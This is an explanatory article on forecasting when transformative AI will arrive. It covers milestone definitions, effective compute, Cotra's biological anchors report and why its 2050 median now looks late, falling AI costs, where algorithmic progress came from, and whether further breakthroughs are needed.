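# Forecasting when transformative AI will arrive: computing cost, missing breakthroughs and AI-assisted research

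## What is being forecast, and what are the two bottlenecks?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence (AI) whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the industrial revolution. Estimates of when it will arrive differ by decades and have changed quickly. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe one such change in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. In 2020, users of the prediction website Metaculus put the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a loose name for AI with human-level ability in most fields) at about 2070. By early 2026 they put it at about 2033.

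Two obstacles may keep today's AI from reaching that point. The necessary computation may cost too much, or researchers may lack ideas that no amount of computation can replace. AI also helps with the research that could remove both obstacles, so a forecaster has to estimate how much that research will speed up as AI improves.

### Arrival of what?

Sarma and colleagues trace the term "transformative AI" to Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 defined it as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Later forecasters often replaced this with something easier to measure, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. That is still hard to forecast, because growth depends on laws, factories and habits as well as on software, and economists might recognise the change only years after it began. Many forecasters therefore forecast a narrower milestone,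 defined by what an AI system can do.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, frequently uses three of these milestones. The earliest is the Automated Coder (AC). The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) places it at the point where a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The definition only compares these two losses, so an AI can meet it without any actual layoffs and without beating every engineer at every task.

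A company with an Automated Coder could have almost any experiment programmed quickly, but it might still need people to decide which experiments are worth running. That takes what forecasters call research taste, the skill of choosing promising ideas and drawing the right conclusions from the results. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) also has research taste, and a company with an SAR would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI.

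An SAR could still be a poor lawyer or physician. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as the top human experts at nearly every kind of mental work, which Sarma and colleagues take to include adapting to new situations and learning new skills. Some other definitions of AGI require only that it match a typical worker.

The answer to "when?" therefore depends on the milestone. The AC should come before the SAR, since research includes coding and much else. TED-AI probably comes after the SAR, perhaps soon after if an SAR can quickly build better AI. Transformative AI could arrive years after TED-AI if firms and governments adopt the technology slowly, or before it if AI that falls short of top experts in some fields still automates enough of the economy.

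Sarma and colleagues separate three events that people often confuse: a capability first exists, then organisations put it to use, then the effects show up in productivity, jobs or security. Productivity across American manufacturing rose only two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but rapid adoption does not by itself mean that the economy has changed. An AI researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. The newsletter writer thezvi adds another date that people may have in mind, the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

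Forecasts can differ by decades depending on what is being forecast. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap partly to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Wording probably matters too, since they report that a change of framing can shift answers about the same milestone by ten to fifteen years.

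### Compute and effective compute

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train, run or experiment with AI systems. Researchers count it in elementary operations, such as a single addition or multiplication. Today's leading systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values. Compute matters because these systems have tended to become more capable as developers used more of it to set those values.

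Developers use compute in three ways. They use training compute to build the system, running enormous amounts of text and other data through the network and adjusting its values step by step. They use inference compute to run the finished system each time someone uses it, so the amount needed grows with the number of users and with how long the AI works on each task. Researchers use experiment compute to test which methods work before committing to a full training run.

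Training, inference and experiments all draw on the same stock of chips, and each can hold up progress. Too little training compute limits how capable the next system can be. Expensive inference limits how many copies of it can work at once, and an AI researcher that costs more to run than a human scientist would change little. A shortage of experiment compute slows research even when AI can write the code in seconds, because the experiment still has to run.

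According to Sarma and colleagues, the training compute of the most advanced models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Methods have improved over the same period, so that developers need fewer operations to reach a given level of performance. Forecasters combine the two trends in a single quantity:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency of the algorithms

Suppose a developer trained last year's model with 10²⁵ operations. This year it uses four times as many, with new methods that need only a third as many operations as the old ones to reach the same test scores. Effective compute has grown by a factor of 4 × 3 = 12, to the equivalent of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations with last year's methods. A second year at the same rates would bring the total growth to a factor of 144.

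The efficiency factor may change depending on which tests are used to compare the old and new methods. The calculation also assumes that the old methods would eventually have reached the same test scores, given enough operations. If they never would have, no number can express the efficiency gain, and effective compute is no longer a useful measure of how much progress is still needed.

### The two bottlenecks

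The LED lamp, now the ordinary household light, went through both kinds of delay. Engineers had practical red LEDs in 1962, but white light also needs a blue component, and for three decades nobody could make a bright blue LED. Buying more red LEDs would not have produced white light, however much money was spent. This is an innovation bottleneck, in which an idea is missing and no affordable amount of the existing technology can make up for it.

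In 1993 Shuji Nakamura, then at the Japanese company Nichia, demonstrated a bright blue LED. White LED lamps soon followed, but for years they cost far more than most households would pay. This later delay was a cost bottleneck, because the method already worked but manufacturers had to bring the price down before the lamps could replace older bulbs.

The two bottlenecks require different evidence. A chart of falling LED prices would have been little help in 1980 for predicting when the white LED lamp would arrive, but by 2000 it was probably the best guide available. For AI, if known methods would suffice with enough compute, a forecaster can estimate how much effective compute the task requires, then project prices, spending and efficiency to find when that much will be available. If a breakthrough is missing, that projection gives at best the earliest possible date, and the forecaster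 also has to judge when the idea will come. If both bottlenecks exist, the date depends on whichever lasts longer.

Small efficiency gains count as reductions in computing cost. A method that is three times as efficient produces a known result for a third of the cost. A breakthrough here means an advance that makes possible capabilities that scaling and small refinements would not reach within the forecast period.

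In practice, the boundary between efficiency gains and breakthroughs is blurred. An idea that cuts the necessary compute a millionfold is technically an efficiency gain, but if nobody could have had the original amount, it has the same effect as a breakthrough. Many small gains can add up to the same effect. The blue LED could be classified as one breakthrough or many refinements, because researchers had made dim ones by the early 1970s and the bright version came from a long series of improvements in growing and treating gallium nitride crystals.

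AI researchers disagree in the same way about their own field. Sarma and colleagues see the central disagreement in AGI forecasting as whether existing methods will get there with more compute and data, or whether fundamentally new approaches are necessary. They ask separately whether more compute will keep bringing gains and whether those gains lead to general intelligence at all. People who expect scaling to suffice still allow for incremental improvements in design. Some of those who doubt it think a few targeted innovations would be enough, while others expect a more radical departure from existing methods.

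Someone who expects better architectures (designs for the network) could therefore belong to either camp, depending on how large a change they would still call incremental. The camps disagree partly about wording, but also about whether a developer who spent a hundred or a thousand times as much on today's methods would get transformative AI.

### Research at human speed, then research with AI

Research can overcome both bottlenecks, and AI now does part of that research, so many forecasters use a two-stage model. In the first stage, people do most of the work and progress continues at roughly its usual speed. In the second, AI does much of the research and progress is faster. The AC and the SAR are convenient markers of the shift from the first stage to the second, because the AC takes over the programming and the SAR takes over the rest of the research.

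A made-up example shows why the split matters. If transformative AI is twelve years away at the usual pace and the second stage begins after four, eight years' worth of progress remains at that point. If AI then makes progress four times as fast, the rest takes two years, for a total of six. Doubling the speed to eight times saves only one more year. But if the second stage begins after eight years instead of four, the total at fourfold speed rises to nine years. In this example, when AI takes over the research matters more than how fast it then goes.

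Real models let the speed change gradually. It may keep rising as better AI does more of the work, or fall back if the remaining ideas are much harder to find.

The relevant speed is the progress multiplier, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up AI progress as a whole. It is easily confused with uplift, the factor by which AI assistance multiplies the output of a worker or team on a stated kind of work, such as coding. The progress multiplier is usually smaller. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, suggests one reason is that faster coding can raise total output only by a limited amount if the other work is a strict bottleneck.

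The arithmetic is simple. Let *s* be the share of working time that a researcher used to spend on coding, and *u* the coding uplift. If the other work goes no faster, the researcher's overall speedup is

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*u*)

If a researcher spends half their time coding, a tenfold coding uplift speeds up their work overall by a factor of 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. Even instant coding would only double their speed. The strict bottleneck is an extreme assumption, because researchers who can code faster may change how they work and try ten things where they once thought hard about one. But the formula covers only the researcher's own time, and experiments also need chips, which faster coding does not speed up.

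Uplift has more than one meaning even for a single worker. In a survey on AI use, METR (2026) asked separately about gains in speed and gains in the value of the work. These differ when AI makes it easy to produce things that were hardly worth producing. For example, an analyst who makes ten charts in the time one used to take has not produced ten times as much value if only one chart was needed. METR also warns that people find it difficult to answer such complex quantitative questions accurately.

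Uplift can be much larger than the speedup in overall progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* covers a METR investigation in which staff at the AI company Anthropic rated themselves about 12 times as productive with AI. The company's models, however, were improving on tests about 1.9 times as fast as before.

### How to read a forecast date

A careful forecast is a probability distribution that spreads the forecaster's confidence across many possible arrival dates. A forecaster might give a 10% chance of arrival by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2033 and 90% by the end of 2070. The median is the end of 2033, which means that arrival is as likely before that date as after it. The chance of arrival during 2033 itself might be well under 10%. The distribution is also lopsided, with the 10% point five years before the median and the 90% point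 thirty-seven years after it. This is common when many different problems could cause long delays.

A forecaster's median can also move later just because time passes. Suppose the forecaster had put a 10% chance on transformative AI arriving by the end of 2028, and it hasn't arrived by then. That 10% is ruled out, so the new median is the date by which the old forecast gave a 55% chance of arrival, somewhat later than the old median of 2033. The median moves earlier only if the forecaster gets new evidence or changes their reasoning.

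One late arrival does not refute a forecast either, because, as thezvi points out in *AI #194*, the event comes after the median of a well-calibrated distribution half the time. He compares this to the 2016 election, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a real chance while others were almost certain that Hillary Clinton would win. If Clinton had won, Silver would have deserved to lose only a little credibility. But because a single outcome is such weak evidence, these forecasts are hard to check. Weather forecasters can compare thousands of their probabilities with what happened, whereas Sarma and colleagues find that AGI forecasting has no set of resolved predictions to test forecasters against.

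Many forecasts are also conditional. When members of the AI Futures Project wrote in November 2026 that an SAR was likely in 2027, they added that this assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. To estimate the overall chance of arrival, a reader has to account for the possibility that developers or governments will slow progress. Suppose the chance of arrival by some year is 60% without a slowdown and 20% with one, and the reader thinks a slowdown has a 30% chance of happening. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48%.

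## What dates follow if cost is the only obstacle?

If cost is the only obstacle, the forecast date is the first year in which a developer can afford the compute needed for transformative AI. The amount needed falls as algorithms improve.

The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), usually called the biological anchors report. Cotra was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. She asked when a developer could first afford to train a single model that would be transformative when running in many copies. The model itself could arrive some years after that date.

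### How much compute would be enough?

Nobody had trained such a model in 2020, so Cotra could not measure the cost directly. She took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation it takes to produce a brain. That question has several defensible answers, and Cotra used six, the "anchors". For each, she estimated a probability distribution over the number of operations needed to train the model with 2020 algorithms.

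Two anchors are based directly on biological computation. The lifetime anchor uses the computation one brain performs from birth to age 32. Cotra adjusted this figure upwards, partly because human designs are usually less efficient than nature's, and got a median of about 10²⁸ operations. The evolution anchor uses the computation performed by all nervous systems since the first neurons appeared. According to a 2022 summary of the report by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each computing as much as a nematode worm. This gives a median of 10⁴¹ operations, ten trillion times the lifetime figure.

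Three more anchors start from a neural network that does roughly as much computation per second as a brain and ask how much training it would need. Much depends on what Cotra calls the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much data the model has to process before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. When a model predicts the next word of a text, the answer comes almost immediately. When it is learning to run a company, the answer might take months. The calculation is

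training compute = operations per second × horizon length in seconds × number of training examples

where a "second" is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person takes in during one second, or three to four words of easy text. Cotra's central estimates were about 10¹⁶ operations per second and 2 × 10¹³ examples. With a horizon of 30 seconds, the product is 6 × 10³⁰ operations. A horizon a thousand times longer makes training a thousand times more expensive, and Cotra considered horizons from one second to about 32 years. She named this as the largest source of uncertainty in the whole forecast.

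The genome anchor also uses the brain's computing speed, but it gives the model only as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes. It assumes a long horizon because, in evolution too, it took a long time for a change to prove useful or not.

| Anchor | Weight | Median operations needed, 2020 algorithms | Requirement halves every | Largest total reduction | Median affordable in about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
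| Lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 100-fold | 2028 |
| Short horizon (1 second to 17 minutes) | 15% | 10³¹ | 3 years | 100-fold | 2035 |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 1,000-fold | 2043 |
| Medium horizon (17 minutes to 12 days) | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 1,000-fold | 2046 |
| Long horizon (12 days to 32 years) | 20% | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 10,000-fold | 2065 |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 100,000-fold | 2080 |

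Cotra weighted each anchor by how plausible she judged it to be. The weights add up to 90%, and she kept the other 10% for the possibility that all six anchors are far too low. The medians are rough, and Epoch AI's summary puts some up to ten times higher or lower. The dates in the last column come from a simple calculation that combines each median with the price and spending trends below, while Cotra's own model uses the whole distributions.

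### When could a developer afford it?

Cotra expected spending to rise quickly until 2025 and more slowly afterwards, so her long-run projection starts in that year. She assumed that a dollar would then buy 4 × 10¹⁷ operations and that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion, which gives 4 × 10²⁶ operations for that run. After 2025, she assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years and the largest budget would double every two years.

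Because budgets cannot double forever, Cotra capped them at 1% of the gross domestic product of the world's largest economy, based on what countries had spent on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. The cap was about $200 billion in 2020, and a budget that doubles every two years from $1 billion reaches it in about 2040. After that, affordable compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper and the economy expands. This slower growth is why the dates in the table are so far apart for the more demanding anchors.

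Cotra's combined estimate gave a 10% chance that training would be affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting more precision than the method had.

Two years later she moved her own median to about 2040 and raised her estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Her most important reason was that she now thought a less capable model would be enough. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost any job a person can do remotely, but by 2022 she thought it would only need to automate most AI research, since the resulting AI researchers could build the rest. AI research also looked easier to learn with short horizons. Separately, she found that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much compute in 2020 as she had estimated.

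### A worked example

Round numbers make it easier to see which assumptions matter. Suppose that transformative AI needs 10³² operations with 2025 algorithms, and that the largest budget in 2025 buys 10²⁶. The gap is a factor of one million. Every year a dollar buys 1.3 times as much compute, the largest budget grows 1.4-fold, and algorithms become 1.3 times as efficient. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 1.3 × 1.4 × 1.3, or about 2.37, a year. The number of years needed is

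*t* = ln(1,000,000) / ln(2.37) ≈ 16

which gives 2041.

If algorithms instead become three times as efficient each year, with all else unchanged, effective compute grows 5.46-fold a year and the gap closes in about eight years, in 2033. If algorithms did not improve at all, it would take 23 years, until 2048. The fifteen-year difference comes entirely from the rate of algorithmic progress, because both cases assume the same requirement, chips and budgets.

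If transformative AI needed a hundred times more compute than assumed, it would arrive about five years later at the slower rate of algorithmic progress and less than three years later at the faster one. Effective compute grows so quickly that even a very large error in the anchors would move the date by only a few years, so people who find the anchors absurd are often too quick to call the forecast worthless. An error in the growth rate matters more because it compounds every year.

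### What if an idea is missing?

The calculation treats new ideas as a steady gain in efficiency. Cotra distinguished steady gains from breakthroughs, but her forecast relies mostly on the former. If transformative AI also requires breakthroughs that haven't been made, affordable compute can reach the required level without transformative AI arriving.

In *Biological Anchors* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander describes an earlier forecast of this kind. In 1988, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power, extrapolated the growth of computers, and predicted human-level AI by 2010. His hardware forecast was off by only two years, since computers reached his projected 2010 level in 2008, but human-level AI did not appear.

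Alexander suggests Cotra could answer that Moravec compared the brain with the computing power needed to *run* a program of similar ability, and ignored the far larger amount needed to train one. Cotra's figure for running the program is only about a thousand times higher than Moravec's, but she adds a training run of roughly 10³³ operations. On this view, Moravec left out most of the computation required, which could explain his error without a missing idea.

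Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, objected more broadly that he expected some paradigm change to make the whole calculation irrelevant, in a way that no efficiency trend could capture. Alexander compares this to aircraft, which nobody could build in 1900 but engineers could build in 1920. The falling price of engines would not have been a good way to predict that change.

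Cotra's defence rests partly on the history of the field. Researchers proposed many of the successful methods in deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) decades before there was enough compute to make them competitive. She also regarded her forecast as something like an upper bound on the arrival date, because training one enormous model is an unusually crude way to build AI, and transformative AI would come sooner if somebody found a better way. She therefore thought her model underestimated the probability of transformative AI by later dates, when researchers would probably have found other routes, but overestimated it for early dates because of unforeseen obstacles such as regulation.

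This is a good reply if the missing idea is a shortcut, but not if the crude method would never work. Cotra allowed for that possibility, and in 2022 she described her model as assuming an 80% chance that 2020 techniques would suffice with a large but not astronomical amount of compute. Much of the disagreement is about whether 80% is reasonable, and the anchors provide almost no evidence on that.

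Believing that an idea is missing doesn't necessarily imply a later date. Yudkowsky's forecast was earlier than Cotra's. He thought that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, the many people looking for a new paradigm would probably find one before then.

### Why 2050 now looks too late

Few forecasters who expect current methods to succeed still give dates in the 2050s. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander revisits Cotra's report to find out why. He relies on a 2025 comparison by John Crox, who checked the growth rates in that report and in Tom Davidson's 2023 follow-up to it against Epoch AI's data and projections.

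Cotra's largest error was in algorithmic progress. She assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%, a threefold improvement. Spending growth and the fall in chip prices were close to what she expected, though she did not account for developers also training models for longer. In total, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the difference on a logarithmic scale, which is the scale that matters for the date.

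GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, and the medium-horizon anchor has a median of 3 × 10³⁴. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it reaches that median in about 21 years, by 2041, whereas 10.7-fold growth gets there in 11 years, by 2031. Cotra's published median was later than 2041 because she expected budgets to grow more slowly after 2025 and efficiency gains to run out eventually.

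Cotra got this parameter badly wrong, and she acknowledged doing "very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained a series of image classifiers until each matched AlexNet, a well-known system from 2012. The best 2019 design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a longer halving time of two to 3.5 years. Image classification is a narrow task with a clear score that researchers could work on improving directly. They can't do that for a transformative model that doesn't exist yet, and training one might require progress on several problems at once.

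Her caution made the error worse, but the main cause was the task used to measure progress. Even a halving time of 16 months is an improvement of only about 1.7-fold a year, far below threefold. According to Alexander, later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ by a factor of ten depending on the task. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, so researchers had already found most of the savings there, while much more remained to be found at the frontier of AI.

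The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist noticed the weak spot early on, pointing out almost in passing that the report's forecast of algorithmic progress rested on a single paper about image classifiers. His main complaint was that the report was a complicated way of restating the assumption that Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing, would continue. Alexander thinks that complaint was mistaken, because a forecast can depend on a background assumption and still tell us something.

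Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, identified a related problem. Cotra used wide distributions for the compute requirement but single values for variables such as algorithmic efficiency, which made the final forecast overconfident. In the worked example above, a forecaster who is certain that algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year sees no chance of arrival before 2041. If the forecaster thinks 1.3-fold and threefold improvement are equally likely, the chance of arrival by 2033 is 50%. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance of arrival by the dates many forecasters now consider most likely.

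Alexander concludes that the framework was sound but its inputs were wrong. When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model, the model gave a date of 2030. Alexander also finds that using only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, would have barely changed the forecast. He adds that, when he was writing, no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky expected had happened.

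The date of 2030 is not purely a result of Cotra's framework, because Davidson's model adds the effect of AI on research itself. A more serious problem is that 2030 counts as a success only because it agrees with what many forecasters now believe. Transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody has tested the compute requirement. The evidence since 2020 bears only on the other half of the calculation, the growth of effective compute. There the framework did well in treating progress as something that developers could buy and researchers could measure.

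A framework that gives 2050 with one set of reasonable inputs and 2030 with another also leaves a lot of room for the forecaster's intuition. Someone who felt in 2020 that 2030 was absurdly early could have found reasons to choose cautious values without meaning to mislead. Alexander answers that the same suspicion could be raised about any forecast, and that very little other research on algorithmic progress existed when Cotra chose her values. This seems a fair defence of Cotra, but it is less reassuring for anyone who uses a model like hers today, because the most important input may again be one that few people have studied.

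### How fast is AI getting cheaper now?

Data on costs are much better than they were in 2020. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks (standard tests) of mathematics, science and games such as chess. That cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It has fallen four times faster than the cost of DNA sequencing and six times faster than the cost of compute.

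One example is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at doctoral level. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75% at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, about 725 times less.

The rate of decline varies widely around the average. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics but only 7- to 10-fold on game-based puzzles. They also fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, by 75-fold a year, and slow to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. Epoch AI's earlier study of six benchmarks found an even wider range, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites separate work on the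 expected cost of getting a correct answer, which fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and only 3.2-fold on another.

Putting 13 into the worked example in place of the threefold gain from algorithms would be a mistake, because the threefold figure measures the drop in compute needed to train a model of a given ability, while Epoch AI's 13-fold figure measures the drop in what customers pay to use one. That price also falls when chips get cheaper, when a small model learns to do what only a large one could do before, or when a company accepts a lower profit. Developers may also tune a small model to do well on popular tests, so that it matches the larger model's score without matching its general ability. The Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* notes that such tuning cannot explain the whole decline, but it does make test scores an imperfect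 measure of what is getting cheaper.

Even a perfect measure of the price of existing capabilities would not show that new ones are near, because a capability has no price until some model has it. Epoch AI, for example, can start tracking the price of a test score only after a model has achieved it. Similarly, the price of red LEDs could not show when a bright blue one would arrive.

Epoch AI's page of current trends, updated in November 2026, shows that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Developers are still paying more for each new level of performance, even as earlier levels become very cheap. Costs should rise this way if existing methods are enough and developers are overcoming a cost bottleneck, but also if developers are spending more and more on methods that will eventually stop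 improving.

The fall in running costs does help predict how soon a new capability would spread. Suppose the first AI able to replace a top scientist costs $100,000 a day to run. Hardly anyone would use it for ordinary research. If its price then fell 13-fold a year, it would cost about $7,700 a day after one year and $600 after two, which is less than many scientists cost to employ. Cheaper models can also bring new capabilities closer, because a company can run more of them on its own research for the same money. How much that helps depends on whether more research of the present kind can solve the remaining problems.

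## Are major breakthroughs still needed?

Cotra's forecast date was too late mainly because algorithms improved about threefold a year on average, rather than the 1.3-fold she had assumed. Engineers may have achieved this through hundreds of small improvements, in which case the gains should continue for as long as people keep working on them. Or two or three big ideas may account for most of the gain, in which case progress over the next decade depends partly on whether somebody has another one.

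### Where past gains came from

Researchers measure a new method's efficiency by its compute-equivalent gain. A method that matches the old method's score with a tenth of the operations has a gain of ten. For language models, the score is usually the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen.

For years, algorithms seemed to improve smoothly. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), the Hernandez and Brown paper behind Cotra's estimate, quotes a 2013 review in which Katja Grace compared progress in fields such as chess, Go and physics simulation. Grace found that improvements were mostly incremental and that algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much as hardware. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a trend to hundreds of language models and estimated that algorithms had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, doubling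 about every eight months. A trend like this measures the total gain without identifying the methods that produced it.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for those methods by experiment. They began with ablations, which remove or replace one component of a working system to find out how much it contributes. They used a small transformer, the network design introduced in 2017 that nearly all leading language models now use. They replaced modern components, such as the procedure that adjusts the network's values and the way the network keeps track of word order, with older versions. Then they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

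The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains, including the one from switching to a transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold total, but the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold gain. Some improvements were hard to test this way, including better training data and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. Including published estimates for those raises the total to about 76-fold. That still leaves unexplained a factor of about 290 in the gain Ho and colleagues measured.

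Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing gain by comparing designs at different sizes. They trained transformers and LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, a leading design for language before 2017) with up to 29 million adjustable values. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

This happens whenever one design benefits more than another from extra compute. The part of the loss that training can still remove typically falls as a power of the compute *C*:

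removable loss = *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

where a larger *b* means that extra compute helps more. If the old design has exponent *b*₁ and the new one *b*₂, setting the two losses equal gives

compute-equivalent gain = constant × *C*^(1 − *b*₁/*b*₂)

where *C* is now the compute that the old design uses. With made-up exponents of 0.07 and 0.10, the gain grows as *C*^0.3, so a thousand times more compute makes the new design's advantage eight times larger. With equal exponents the advantage is the same at every scale, which is roughly what the experiments found for the changes to transformers since 2017.

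Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to the budget of a notable model in 2023, about 10²² operations, and got a total gain of 3,360:

| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share of total gain (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6-fold | 12% |

The second row records the correction of a mistake. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. The 3.7 is uncertain because it is unclear how many developers had followed the older advice.

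The 352 figure needs even more caution because it extends a curve from models about 6,000 times smaller than GPT-3, and a small error in the LSTM's exponent would change it a lot. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs, so better tuning might close part of the gap. The ranking looks more reliable than the number, because the first two rows still made up most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction.

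If they are right, growth in compute explains much of the smooth trend. Compute budgets for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, and the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the budget, so measured efficiency rises even in a year when nobody improves the transformer. Mixture-of-experts transformers on growing budgets gain about 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays constant at twofold.

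The two factors in the formula for effective compute are thus not independent. If budgets stopped growing, much of the efficiency gain might stop too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme version, in which a better algorithm has no benefit until the developer has enough training compute to use it.

Without the transformer, a rough guess from these figures is that language models would have been about four years behind in 2023, and falling further behind. An LSTM trained on a 2023 budget would have performed like a transformer trained with 352 times less compute, which developers could already afford in about 2019. The delay would probably have been longer, because LSTMs process text one step at a time and make poor use of chips that do many calculations at once. Even so, by this estimate, progress would have continued more slowly without a major breakthrough.

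The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) attributes the efficiency gains largely to many incremental changes rather than to a few ideas.

Whether major breakthroughs are still needed may depend on the period a forecaster extrapolates from. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes how he and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, studied datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement than better designs did, and the data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter text and to generate it artificially. The transformer was already two years old in 2019, so both findings fit a history of one major breakthrough followed by years of incremental work. A forecaster who extrapolates the trend since 2019 therefore doesn't have to assume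 further breakthroughs, while one who extrapolates the trend since 2012 is assuming another advance as important as the transformer.

### Were reasoning models a breakthrough?

The experiments cover methods up to 2023, and the biggest change since then is probably the reasoning model, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in 2024. Developers build one by giving a language model many problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model writes out long attempts, and training makes the steps that lead to correct answers more likely. This is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards instead of from examples to copy. The finished model also works longer on each question, which makes it more expensive to run.

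The change looks moderate by one measure. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that it was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, the compute used in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Compute budgets that grow 4.1-fold a year increase tenfold in about 20 months.

In mathematics the change was far larger. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that in 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in the autumn of 2026 an OpenAI system solved one of the seven famous Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. Twenty more months of ordinary scaling would have been very unlikely to produce the same improvement, so reasoning models were probably a breakthrough, at least for mathematics.

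Both camps can cite this case as support. People who expected existing methods to suffice can point out that reinforcement learning was decades old and the network was still a transformer, while others can cite it as evidence that text prediction alone would never have produced reliable reasoning. Training a model on checkable problems seems simple in hindsight, yet by Patel's count in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), it took two years to get from GPT-4 to o1. He expected harder problems to take longer.

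### What researchers think is missing

Many people at the leading AI companies do not expect to need another idea of that size. Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, describes the companies' plan as a bet that training models on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of simulated environments will produce general problem-solving skill. Supporters point out that developers solved decades of supposedly fundamental research problems in language processing by applying enough compute. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic was even more confident on Patel's podcast in 2025. He argued that even if progress in AI stalled completely, companies could easily collect data on white-collar tasks, and we should expect those tasks to be automated within five years.

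A second group expects today's approach to work once researchers add something important. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that the field was moving from an age of scaling to an age of research. He thinks models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and calls this a very fundamental problem. A month earlier on the same podcast, Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, said AGI was a decade away and the remaining problems were tractable but difficult.

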